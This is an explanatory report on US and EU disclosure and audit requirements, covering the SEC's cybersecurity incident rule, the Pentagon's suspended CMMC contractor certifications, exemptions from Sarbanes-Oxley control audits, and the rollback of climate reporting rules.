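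That number alone doesn't prove that companies were hiding attacks, since most attacks are minor. But companies had good reason to hide them, because investors couldn't tell a company that was hiding a breach from one that hadn't had one. Dye's explanation of why voluntary disclosure fails therefore fits breaches especially well. The SEC cites a study in which share prices fell by an average of 0.84% more than those of comparable companies in the three days after news of a cyberattack, an average loss of $495 million. Suppose that 350 of the 7,416 companies that filed a Form 8-K in 2022 had suffered such an attack, ten times the number that reported one. Then 315 of the 7,381 companies that reported nothing, or about 4%, would be hiding an attack. Investors would lower the share price of a silent company by roughly 0.04%, while a company that disclosed an attack would lose 0.84%.

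The SEC proposed its rule in March 2022, received more than 150 comment letters, and adopted a narrower version by three votes to two on July 26, 2023.

### What the 2023 rule requires

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business. Because a company could gain time by putting off the decision, the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay".

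Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on Monday, March 2, and concludes on Thursday, March 12, that the thieves took enough customer data to be material. It must file by Wednesday, March 18, even if its engineers are still removing the intruder. If it doesn't yet know the cost, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days of finding out. Deliberately postponing the committee meeting at which it would normally decide whether a breach is material counts as unreasonable delay.

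The US attorney general can postpone a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only on national security grounds. Any delay beyond those 120 days needs the SEC's approval.

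Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, requires a company to describe in its annual report any processes it has for managing material cybersecurity risks. The company must also say whether such risks have materially affected it or are likely to, how the board oversees them, and what expertise the responsible managers have. It must disclose whether it uses outside assessors or auditors, but it doesn't have to name them or report what they found.

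### Why the SEC did not require an audit

A few commenters asked the SEC to make companies measure their cybersecurity risk through independent assessments, and two asked it to make companies disclose whether a third party had audited their security. Another wanted companies to disclose whether they used the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards. The SEC rejected all three ideas, reasoning that nobody had identified security metrics suitable for a mandate and that companies could publish such information voluntarily.

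The lack of agreed criteria made it harder to require audits, but probably not impossible. Companies had several frameworks available, including NIST's and one that the American Institute of CPAs published in 2017 for examinations of cybersecurity programs. None had the standing that COSO's internal control framework had among accountants by 2002. But COSO's framework was also general, and the SEC dealt with that under Section 404 by requiring managers to name the framework they used.

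Security is also harder to audit than financial controls because a flaw in network security may leave no trace until someone exploits it, while a flawed accounting control tends to leave errors in the accounts that an auditor can find by checking transactions. Another difficulty is that attackers change their methods to get around whatever controls the auditor tested.

The SEC also said it wanted to inform investors without influencing how companies defended themselves. An audit would have made that difficult, because companies would have arranged their security to satisfy the audit criteria. The statements Item 106 requires would give an auditor little to check in any case. An auditor could confirm that a committee exists and receives quarterly briefings, but investors still wouldn't know whether the company had left an old server open to the internet.

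Many commenters worried that describing how a company detects intrusions could help future attackers, and that news of an unrepaired flaw could draw attacks on every company using the same software. The SEC partly agreed. It dropped proposed requirements to describe prevention and recovery measures and to report whether an attack was ongoing, and it let companies withhold technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response. This concern explains why the published statements contain little detail, but not why they aren't audited, since an auditor can examine sensitive records privately and publish only a conclusion.

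The SEC relied on legal liability to keep Item 1.05 reports accurate. Commenters had asked it to let companies "furnish" the reports rather than "file" them, which would have carried less liability. The SEC refused, reasoning that liability would make the reports more reliable. It protected companies from some fraud claims over missed deadlines, but not from claims over false statements.

### SolarWinds and the limits of liability

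The case against the software company SolarWinds became the main test of how far the SEC could go in requiring companies to be honest about their security. Russian government hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' software, which thousands of customers installed before the attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated its security and understated its risks.

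In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He found the risk warnings in the company's filings adequate and rejected the claim that its first reports of the attack were misleading. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, because the statement made specific assurances about passwords and access controls that the SEC said were false. He also rejected the SEC's argument that the internal accounting controls required by the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 include cybersecurity controls. If he had accepted it, the SEC could have used the law to punish poor security.

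The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, so no jury considered them. A company could reasonably conclude from the ruling that a precise claim about its passwords carries more legal risk than a general warning that hackers might get in. Liability discourages false statements, but it also discourages statements specific enough to be proved false, and an auditor would need statements that specific.

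The SEC had more success with settlements. In October 2024, four companies that the same hackers had compromised, including the technology company Unisys, paid penalties of about $1 million to $4 million each for playing down the breaches. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the SEC should treat hacked companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

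### What companies filed

Larger companies had to comply with Item 1.05 from December 18, 2023, and smaller ones from June 2024. Several early filers reported incidents they had not found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had read some senior executives' email, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations.

A month later UnitedHealth, a health insurer, reported an attack on Change Healthcare, its subsidiary that processes medical claims. It blamed a suspected government-linked hacker and had not determined that the attack was likely to have a material financial effect. The attackers were a criminal ransomware group, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024. Investors learned of the attack within a day or so and could see pharmacies struggling to process prescriptions while the company worked out the cost, though opponents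 of the rule could cite the filing as an example of premature disclosure.

In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings reminded companies that Item 1.05 is only for material incidents. Companies could report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for miscellaneous events. Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in the following year. Companies made about 50 cybersecurity filings under Item 8.01 after the reminder. These counts come from SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from the securities industry's main trade association and four banking groups.

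After the SEC asked companies to move immaterial incidents out of Item 1.05, they began reporting them under Item 8.01. SIFMA argues that this shift shows Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies disclose incidents anyway. But companies' willingness to volunteer minor incidents is little evidence that they would volunteer serious ones, and Item 8.01 has no deadline.

### The campaign to repeal the rule

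In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), the same five groups had already asked the SEC to drop Item 1.05. They object that companies must publish while still fighting off an attack they know little about. Other hackers may then join in, insurers may use a hasty filing to deny coverage, and shareholders may sue over details that prove wrong. Financial firms already report attacks confidentially under at least ten federal requirements. The groups also consider the attorney general's power to postpone a filing too narrow and too slow to help much.

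The rule has also given extortionists a new threat. In November 2023, before the rule was in force, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to report the breach within four days.

The 2026 letter adds Item 106 to the list for repeal. SIFMA complains that the annual descriptions have become so alike that investors learn little from them, and that they give attackers a guide to each company's defenses. These complaints conflict, because a description that would fit any company is of little use to a hacker. The first complaint is more convincing, and companies' voluntary climate reports about their committees had a similar problem. But repeal would return companies to the 2011 and 2018 guidance, which also produced generic text.

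Investors' representatives supported mandatory disclosure when the SEC wrote the rule. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee backed both the incident reports and the annual descriptions, and wanted companies to explain how they had judged an incident material. One commenter argued that investors should not have to "intuit the meaning of a company's silence". Opponents had some evidence that investors were less interested than this support suggests. In one commenter's survey of 192 of its members, 64.3% reported that their investors had not raised cybersecurity with them, though those investors may not have known that there was an attack to ask about.

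The SEC answered the objection about confidential reports in 2023 by pointing out that they serve regulators and leave investors uninformed. Its current leadership is more sympathetic to repeal. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on cutting back Regulation S-K, and he had already declined to require specific AI risk disclosures. The SEC (2026) has since proposed changing the regulation's executive pay requirements, but it does not appear to have proposed any change to the cybersecurity items, which remain in force.

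### Where regulators do require audits

New York's financial regulator and California's privacy agency both require audits of cybersecurity, but the results stay private.

| Requirement | Who checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule, 2023 | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | The public sees the company's own description |
| New York financial regulation, as amended in 2023 | Internal or external auditors, for the largest firms only | The firm, and the regulator if it asks |
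| California privacy rules, in force since 2026 | An internal or external auditor | The company's managers; the state receives a signed certification |

New York's audit requirement covers banks, insurers and other licensed firms with at least $20 million in annual revenue from the state and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total revenue. The auditors may be the firm's own staff if management cannot influence their decisions. Every firm under the regulation, large or small, must also send the regulator an annual statement, signed by its chief executive and head of information security, saying either that it materially complied or where it fell short.

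California's rules apply to companies that handle personal data on a large scale, such as those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it. The auditor reviews measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, and cannot rely mainly on managers' word. An executive then certifies to the state, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue must send their first certifications by April 1, 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030.

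Because there were no agreed criteria, both agencies wrote the security measures into their own rules. Keeping the reports private also avoids showing attackers a company's weaknesses, and SIFMA itself argues that companies should share operational details confidentially with regulators. The Pentagon requires outside checks of some contractors, but it too wants the results for its own use as a customer. Investors don't have similar access. If a New York bank's auditors found serious flaws in its security, its shareholders would still have only the bank's own description in the annual report.

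## What happened when the Pentagon required outside checks of contractors' cybersecurity?

The US Defense Department, now also called the War Department, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive military information on their own computers, and for years the department took their word that it was safe. The department then planned to require companies holding the more sensitive information to have a certificate from an outside assessor to win many contracts after November 10, 2026. In July 2026 it suspended the requirement, which was the clearest case of a government trying to replace self-attestation of security practices with outside assessment.

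### Companies vouch for themselves

Officials call the more sensitive material controlled unclassified information. It isn't secret, but a law or government policy requires whoever holds it to protect it. A drawing of a missile part might qualify. A standard clause in defense contracts requires companies with such information to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and gave them until the end of 2017 to do so. One is multi-factor authentication, which means users need something like a token or a code as well as a password.

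A company vouched for its own cybersecurity by signing the contract. The Pentagon's 2017 guidance let a company comply even with gaps in its security if it had a written security plan and a list of the gaps it meant to close. The guidance set no deadline for closing them.

In June 2018 the secretary of defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found security deficiencies at all nine contractors the auditors tested. Seven did not enforce multi-factor authentication, seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known flaws in their systems. One company's system administrator said that multi-factor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, although the company's contract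 required it. Another company turned it on during the audit.

The audit covered nine contractors that weren't chosen at random, so it can't show how common these problems were among the 12,075 with contracts worth at least $1 million. Its findings about the Pentagon are harder to discount. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

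The audit also showed that two offices of the department disagreed about how strict the 110 requirements should be, even though these were far more specific than anything the SEC asks companies to describe. The inspector general wanted the department to require passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after three failed logins. The office of the department's chief information officer replied that federal rules on this kind of information prohibited such demands.

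### Scores that could be false

From November 30, 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and enter the result in a government database to be eligible for new contracts. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much the gap matters, so its score can fall as low as −203.

A specific score can be proven false, which made it easier to punish companies for exaggerating. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and whistleblowers who bring a case receive a share of the money. In 2022, Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it misrepresented its cybersecurity. In 2025, Raytheon and a successor business paid $8.4 million, and Georgia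 Tech's research arm paid $875,000 over allegations that included a false score.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired found that the correct score was −142, but the consultant reported only to the company. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

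These cases don't show how many scores are wrong, since they tend to depend on an insider coming forward. The head of one assessment firm told Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score", which is surely an exaggeration from someone who sells outside assessments. But Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors themselves were questioning their self-reported scores in 2026, when those scores reached a record high. A company that sells compliance services ran one of the two industry surveys published that week, so it also had an interest in the answer.

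### How the certification works

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. It added hardly any new security requirements for most contractors but required them to show that they met the existing ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, which depend on the information a contract involves.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
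|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the company, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 | A Defense Department team, every three years |

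At Levels 2 and 3 the company must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements. The contracting officer states the required level when inviting bids, and a company without the required status can't win the contract. The results go to the Pentagon but aren't made public.

A private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, authorizes the outside firms under a contract that costs the Pentagon nothing. Before a firm can assess anyone, a Pentagon team must assess the firm's own network against the 110 requirements. Assessors train and pass exams run by a separate organization, and the lead assessor on each job needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. A firm may not help a company prepare and then assess it. Companies choose and pay their assessors, as they do their financial auditors.

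Level 2 uses the same point system as the self-reported scores. A company that scores at least 88 can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to close its remaining gaps. With narrow exceptions, each of those gaps must be worth only one point. Suppose a machine shop misses ten one-point requirements and two five-point ones. It scores 90 but gets no certificate, because it must fix the five-point gaps first. Once it does, its score is 100 and the 180 days begin. If it hasn't fixed the other ten by the end, the conditional certificate expires.

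The 180-day limit closes a loophole in the 2017 guidance, which let a company leave a gap on its list indefinitely. But the certificate describes the company's security when the assessor visited. For the rest of the three years, the Pentagon relies mainly on the company's own annual affirmation.

### From five levels to none

The more ambitious first version, published in January 2020, had five levels, added the Pentagon's own requirements to NIST's list, and made even companies at the lowest level hire an outside assessor. Contractors objected to its complexity and cost, especially small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers.

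In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three, dropped the extra requirements and let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. It also allowed short-term plans for fixing gaps. The rule establishing this version became final in October 2024. A second rule, which let contracting officers write the requirement into contracts, took effect on November 10, 2025, and began a three-year phase-in.

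| Phase | Planned start | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 | Suspended July 13, 2026 |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |

The second phase therefore did not begin on schedule. Contracting officers must remove requirements for Level 2 outside assessments and Level 3 government assessments from current contracts and invitations to bid, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 security requirements and report attacks. For now the Pentagon enforces these rules through self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments.

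A task force had 60 days to review the program. The Pentagon also asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This support is weak evidence about whether the assessments were worthwhile, because many of those with a reason to respond were contractors who would have had to pay for them. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led the program in its early years, opposed loosening the standard. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the Pentagon has not reinstated the requirement.

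### Too few assessors

Officials gave the shortage of assessors as one reason for the suspension. In DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and that there were about 100 approved assessors. The figure of 100 seems to refer to firms, since GAO reported that in December 2025 there were 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead an assessment.

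By a rough calculation, the 290 lead assessors would need just over seven years to assess 100,000 companies. This assumes that each finishes one assessment a week for 48 weeks a year, a fast pace for checking 110 requirements, each with several detailed objectives. At that pace they would complete 13,920 assessments a year. Certificates last three years, so the first companies would need reassessing twice before the last had their first assessment.

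Davies's comparison overstates how hard the November deadline was to meet, since companies would have needed certificates only as they bid on new contracts. But even if the 100,000 companies had sought certification evenly over three years, the assessors could have handled fewer than half of them. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessment firms to shorten waits and lower fees.

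GAO had warned the Pentagon in March 2026 that it had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO that they did not control the supply, and that senior officials could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program. But the Pentagon did control one of the steps that limited supply. When GAO counted, 14 firms were waiting for the department's own team to assess them, and another 14 had passed that check but lacked final authorization.

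The cost estimates are harder to assess. The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration more recently estimated that the later phases could cost smaller businesses over $7 billion a year. If 100,000 companies each paid the Pentagon's highest figure once every three years, they would spend about $3.9 billion a year, so the larger estimate must include higher fees or other spending, such as preparation.

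Some of that preparation is work that companies had already promised to do by the end of 2017. A shop that buys multi-factor authentication because an assessor is coming is paying to meet the old requirement, much as companies in the first year of Section 404 paid for controls that a 1977 law had required. The cost may still be enough to make the shop stop selling to the Pentagon, but self-assessment would avoid it only if companies claimed security they don't have.

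### Can a buyer build an assessment market faster?

The dates suggest that securities law was a quicker route to outside checks than procurement, although procurement would seem to have the advantage. The Pentagon doesn't have to persuade investors that an assessment is worth the money, and it can refuse to buy from any company without a certificate. It also keeps the results private, which avoids the worry about helping hackers that shaped the SEC's cybersecurity rule.

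| Step | Audits of financial controls | Pentagon certification |
|---|---|---|
| Government commits to outside checks | July 2002 | January 2020 |
| Rules for the checks become final | June 2004 | October 2024 |
| First companies must have them | November 2004 | November 2026, now suspended |
| Time from commitment to deadline | 28 months | 82 months, with the deadline missed |

Section 404 was much easier to introduce because the accounting firms that already audited each company's accounts could also audit its controls, and because it covered only larger companies. The Pentagon had to create a new profession to do its checks, and most of the companies to be checked were small businesses. It couldn't easily exempt them, since a thief can steal the same missile drawing from a ten-person shop as from Raytheon.

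Still, the Pentagon created a market for cybersecurity assessments. There were 633 certified assessors before contracts generally required their work, while the SEC's cybersecurity rule, which requires no audit, created no comparable demand. Procurement can evidently start a market where securities regulators haven't tried, but the Pentagon's experience provides no evidence that procurement can do so faster, or at the scale that 100,000 companies require.

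Part of the difficulty is that the Pentagon loses a supplier if a small manufacturer gives up on the certificate. Officials said they were suspending the requirement to keep such companies. The SEC doesn't depend in this way on the companies it regulates. The Pentagon also had to write its requirement into federal regulations, which took years. Meanwhile, contractors had little reason to buy assessments, and assessment firms had little reason to train assessors.

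The suspension may slow the next attempt. The head of the assessment firm whom Alspach interviewed described a "huge investment" that might not pay off. The Cyber AB has urged the task force to reduce cost and duplicated paperwork while keeping a private market for assessments, but Pentagon officials have not ruled out canceling the program. If they set another deadline, firms will have to decide whether to hire for it, knowing that the department dropped the last one four months before it was due.

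## Why have audit requirements been delayed, narrowed or withdrawn?

Other bodies besides the Pentagon have required outside checks and then backed away from them. Since 2004, Congress and the SEC have exempted one group of companies after another from audits of their financial controls. The SEC stopped defending its climate rule before any company had to follow it, and the EU has released most companies from its sustainability reporting law. Officials usually cite cost, but some requirements have survived complaints about cost for two decades, while others lasted only weeks.

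### Small companies and new listings

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not exempt small companies. Between 2003 and 2009, the SEC repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies with a public float under $75 million because it thought they might find the reports harder to prepare. Their managers eventually had to start reporting, but the SEC kept postponing the auditor's opinion until Congress removed that requirement for them.

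Congress exempted small companies from the audit of internal controls in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which otherwise tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The Accountant reported that the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, had joined the CFA Institute and the Council of Institutional Investors in urging the Senate Banking Committee not to exempt small companies. Earlier postponements had weakened their case, because no small company had yet needed the audit and an exemption would not take away anything investors already had.

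In 2012, the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act exempted newly listed companies from audits of their internal controls for up to five years. The exemption now covers those with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, and it ends early if a company's public float reaches $700 million or it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years.

In 2011, SEC staff advised against relaxing the audit for mid-sized companies, but in 2020 the SEC exempted mid-sized companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a public float under $700 million. It reasoned that much of the audit's cost is fixed, and that companies with little revenue could otherwise spend the money on investment and hiring. Commissioner Allison Lee objected in the *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that the agency could not keep claiming to serve investors while "making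 policy choices they directly oppose".

| Date | Who acted | Companies excused from the auditor's opinion on controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | SEC | Float under $75 million, by repeated postponement |
| 2010 | Congress | The same companies, permanently |
| 2012 | Congress | New listings below a revenue limit, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Revenue under $100 million and float under $700 million |
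| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | Float under $2 billion, or less than five years of reporting |

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the audit only for companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed reports for at least five years. It would average the float over ten trading days, because companies had complained that one day's share price could push them into a costlier category. A company listed for more than five years, with a float of $1.9 billion in 2025, $2.3 billion in 2026 and $2.5 billion in 2027, would first need the audit for fiscal 2027.

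The SEC estimates that the change would exempt 1,596 companies, roughly 60% of those that now need the audit. The 1,146 companies that would remain in the top category account for 93.5% of the market's total float. Managers of the exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls, and auditors would still examine the accounts.

The SEC chose its proposed $2 billion threshold partly to restore an old proportion. When it set the $700 million threshold in 2005, companies above it made up about 18% of those on the main markets and nearly 95% of the float. Companies above $700 million are now 35% of all reporting companies and almost 99% of the float. However, the 2005 threshold determined how quickly companies had to file their reports. The audit of controls was required from $75 million upward, so the old proportion never applied to the audit. Prices have risen by about two-thirds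 since 2005, which would raise the $700 million threshold only to roughly $1.2 billion.

The SEC mainly argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to list and stay listed. The number filing domestic annual reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the agency blames reporting costs for part of the decline. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, replied in a comment letter that several good studies attribute the fall in small listings mainly to other causes, such as the preferences of institutional investors. The SEC's own analysis also gives some reason for doubt, because most small companies already get up to five years without the audit. The proposal would therefore affect their decision to list only if they consider costs six or more years ahead.

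At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 per company, exempting 1,596 companies from the audit would save about $335 million a year, although the SEC expects the audit to cost more at larger companies. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* estimate of more than $400 million in lost fees. In *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, the Center for Audit Quality supports simpler company categories but opposes the exemptions. Its members would lose those fees, but they would also know better than most what the audits find.

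Critics have the stronger case on the five-year rule, which would apply whatever a company's size. Georgiev lists companies that already have the audit but would no longer be required to, because they haven't been reporting for long enough. One is GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It was part of General Electric until 2024, so it was not new to the demands of being a public company. The SEC seems to have anticipated this objection, since it asked commenters whether the largest new companies should need the audit sooner.

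A very large company can currently need the audit about a year after it lists, but the proposal would give even a company worth more than $1 trillion five years. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public by June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The audit concerns their accounts rather than the safety of their models, but unless the companies chose to buy it, their shareholders would have to rely on management's word about financial controls for the first five years.

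A separate New York Stock Exchange proposal would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department, according to *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026). If the SEC approves both proposals, a newly listed company could spend its first five years after listing without internal or external auditors testing its controls.

The SEC had apparently not adopted its proposal by early December 2026. In November it finalized a separate size threshold for deciding which investment advisers count as small businesses when it writes rules (Almazora, 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*).

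### Can the SEC exempt most companies from a law?

Congress wrote Section 404(b), so the SEC can't repeal it, but the SEC can change which companies need the audit. The 2010 exemption covers any company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer", and the SEC defines those terms. It changed the definitions in 2020 and now proposes to abolish the accelerated category.

The legal question is whether Congress meant to give the SEC that much discretion. Congress may have relied on the SEC's definitions knowing that the SEC could revise them. Or it may have meant to exempt only the small companies that the definitions left out in 2010, without letting the SEC revise them to exempt most of the companies still covered. Georgiev doubts that Congress delegated so much power and argues that the proposal raises "major questions", a reference to the Supreme Court doctrine that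 an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. He adds that Congress designed the 2012 exemption to be temporary, while the SEC's would be permanent for any company that stays below $2 billion.

The SEC has a reasonable argument from the 2010 wording and a precedent in the 2020 change. But the 2020 exemption covered only low-revenue companies, which are much easier to describe as the kind Congress meant to exempt.

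Bank regulators have clearer authority. The 1991 bank law let the FDIC choose the size at which a bank needs an audit of its controls, with a minimum of $150 million in assets. The FDIC raised its original $500 million threshold to $1 billion in 2005 and to $5 billion in January 2026. Prices have a little more than doubled since the rules took effect in 1993, so inflation would justify a threshold of about $1.1 billion.

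A listed bank with $4 billion in assets may still need the audit under Section 404(b), but the SEC's proposal would usually remove that requirement too, because the bank's public float would usually be well under $2 billion. The government would still insure the bank's deposits, which was GAO's reason for wanting the audits.

### The SEC abandons its climate rule

Business groups and Republican-led states sued as soon as the SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024, and some environmental groups sued because they thought it was too weak. The courts sent the cases to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. In April the SEC suspended the rule until the litigation ended, but continued to defend it in court.

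The SEC's leadership changed after President Trump took office in January 2025, and in March the commissioners voted to stop defending the rule in court, although a group of Democratic-led states had joined the case to defend it. In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit declined to strike the rule down on the SEC's behalf and put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the formal process or resumed its defense. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule.

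Opponents of the SEC's 2024 climate rule argue that Congress created the agency to protect investors and never clearly authorized it to run a climate reporting system. Supporters reply that the securities laws let the SEC require disclosures it considers necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. Companies have had to disclose some environmental costs since the 1970s, and the 2024 rule covered only climate risks material to investors. The rule's opponents invoked the same major questions doctrine that Georgiev now uses against the SEC's exemptions, and no court has decided the point.

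The materiality limit makes the supporters' argument fairly strong, because a lender's exposure to flooded property is an ordinary investment risk. The requirement to report emissions is harder to defend on that ground, since investors can't tell from a figure in tonnes how much money is at stake. Emissions reporting was also the only part of the rule for which the SEC had planned separate outside assurance.

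A coalition of state financial officers welcomed the repeal, and West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* cites an estimate that it would save companies more than $7.9 billion. Public pension managers opposed it, telling the SEC that the rule would provide information they can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

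The SEC does not appear to have taken a final vote by early December 2026, so the rule is formally in place but has no effect. Repeal may not settle the matter. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal. An agency that reverses a rule has to give a court good reasons, as it did for the original rule.

### The EU keeps the assurance and drops most of the companies

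By the time the first companies reported under the EU's 2022 sustainability directive in early 2025, many European politicians were worried that regulation was holding back the economy. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of regulatory cuts known as the Omnibus. Lawmakers first gave a two-year delay to companies that had not yet started reporting, then considered exempting most of them.

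The European Parliament approved the final text, Directive 2026/470, on December 16, 2025, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on February 24, 2026. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) says the directive entered into force on March 18, 2026, and member states have until March 19, 2027, to write its reporting provisions into national law.

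| | 2022 directive | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Listed companies, and those meeting two of three tests: a €25 million balance sheet, €50 million turnover, 250 employees | Those with more than €450 million turnover and more than 1,000 employees |
| Assurance | Limited, with a possible move to reasonable | Limited |
| Industry-specific standards | Planned | Dropped |

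A furniture maker with 300 employees and €60 million in turnover used to be in scope but no longer is. A commodity trader with €2 billion in turnover and 900 employees is also out of scope, because a company must now exceed both the employee and turnover limits and the trader has too few employees. The trader's suppliers may affect the climate far more than the furniture maker's, though.

Companies that remain in scope still need an outside check of their reporting. Accountancy Europe (2026), which represents the accountancy profession, says the Commission must adopt a standard for limited assurance by July 1, 2027. The Omnibus also limits the information a large company may demand from smaller ones in its supply chain. This reduces the burden on small firms but will probably leave more Scope 3 figures based on industry averages.

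Some companies that had already published reports now fall outside the law. Each member state decides how to treat them during the transition, so Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* predicts temporary differences between countries.

### What made a requirement vulnerable?

The cost to small companies explains the early exemptions from Section 404(b) well. A $200,000 audit is a heavy burden for a company with $5 million in revenue but not for one with $5 billion. Cost doesn't explain an exemption for GE Vernova. The SEC's aim there is to attract new listings, which could justify exempting companies of any size, because the companies an exchange most wants to attract are often the largest.

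Requirements set by legislation were harder for an agency to weaken than those set by its own rules, but legislators could still cut them back. The SEC needed only one vote to stop defending its climate rule. It could narrow Section 404(b), which is legislation, only by changing definitions, and after more than 20 years the largest established companies still need the audit. SIFMA's petition against the rule on reporting cyberattacks is a more direct threat, because the SEC wrote that rule and can withdraw it. The EU's directive was also legislation, and the institutions that passed it cut it back little more than three years later. Congress can also override state laws, which matters for AI.

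The climate rule was the requirement most affected by a change of government. The SEC's Democratic majority adopted it by three votes to two, and the agency abandoned it soon after the presidency changed hands. But Congress's two exemptions from Section 404(b) both became law under President Obama, and the 2012 one passed with large majorities from both parties. A requirement can therefore lose support without a change in power if its cost falls on companies that legislators from both parties like to help.

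Requirements were somewhat better protected once companies had spent money complying with them. No company had ever filed under the SEC's climate rule, so no auditor was earning fees from it and no investor was used to reading the reports. Audits of financial controls had auditors and investors to defend them, but Congress still exempted small companies in 2010 and gave many newly listed companies a temporary exemption in 2012. The small companies had never had the audit, and companies that had yet to list had no public shareholders to object.

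But companies that have paid to comply don't necessarily want to continue. After the SEC exempted some companies from the audit in 2020, far fewer of them bought it, although many already had the documentation it requires. Some of the first companies to report under Europe's rules lobbied for the cuts even though they had already spent money on new data systems. Their earlier spending reduced the cost of the next report, but leaving the system cost even less.

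## When do outside auditors report what they find?

Where outside audits are still required, their value depends on whether auditors will report bad news about the companies that usually choose and pay them. Auditors know that a company that dislikes their conclusions can hire someone else the next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then had other people repeat the auditors' measurements.

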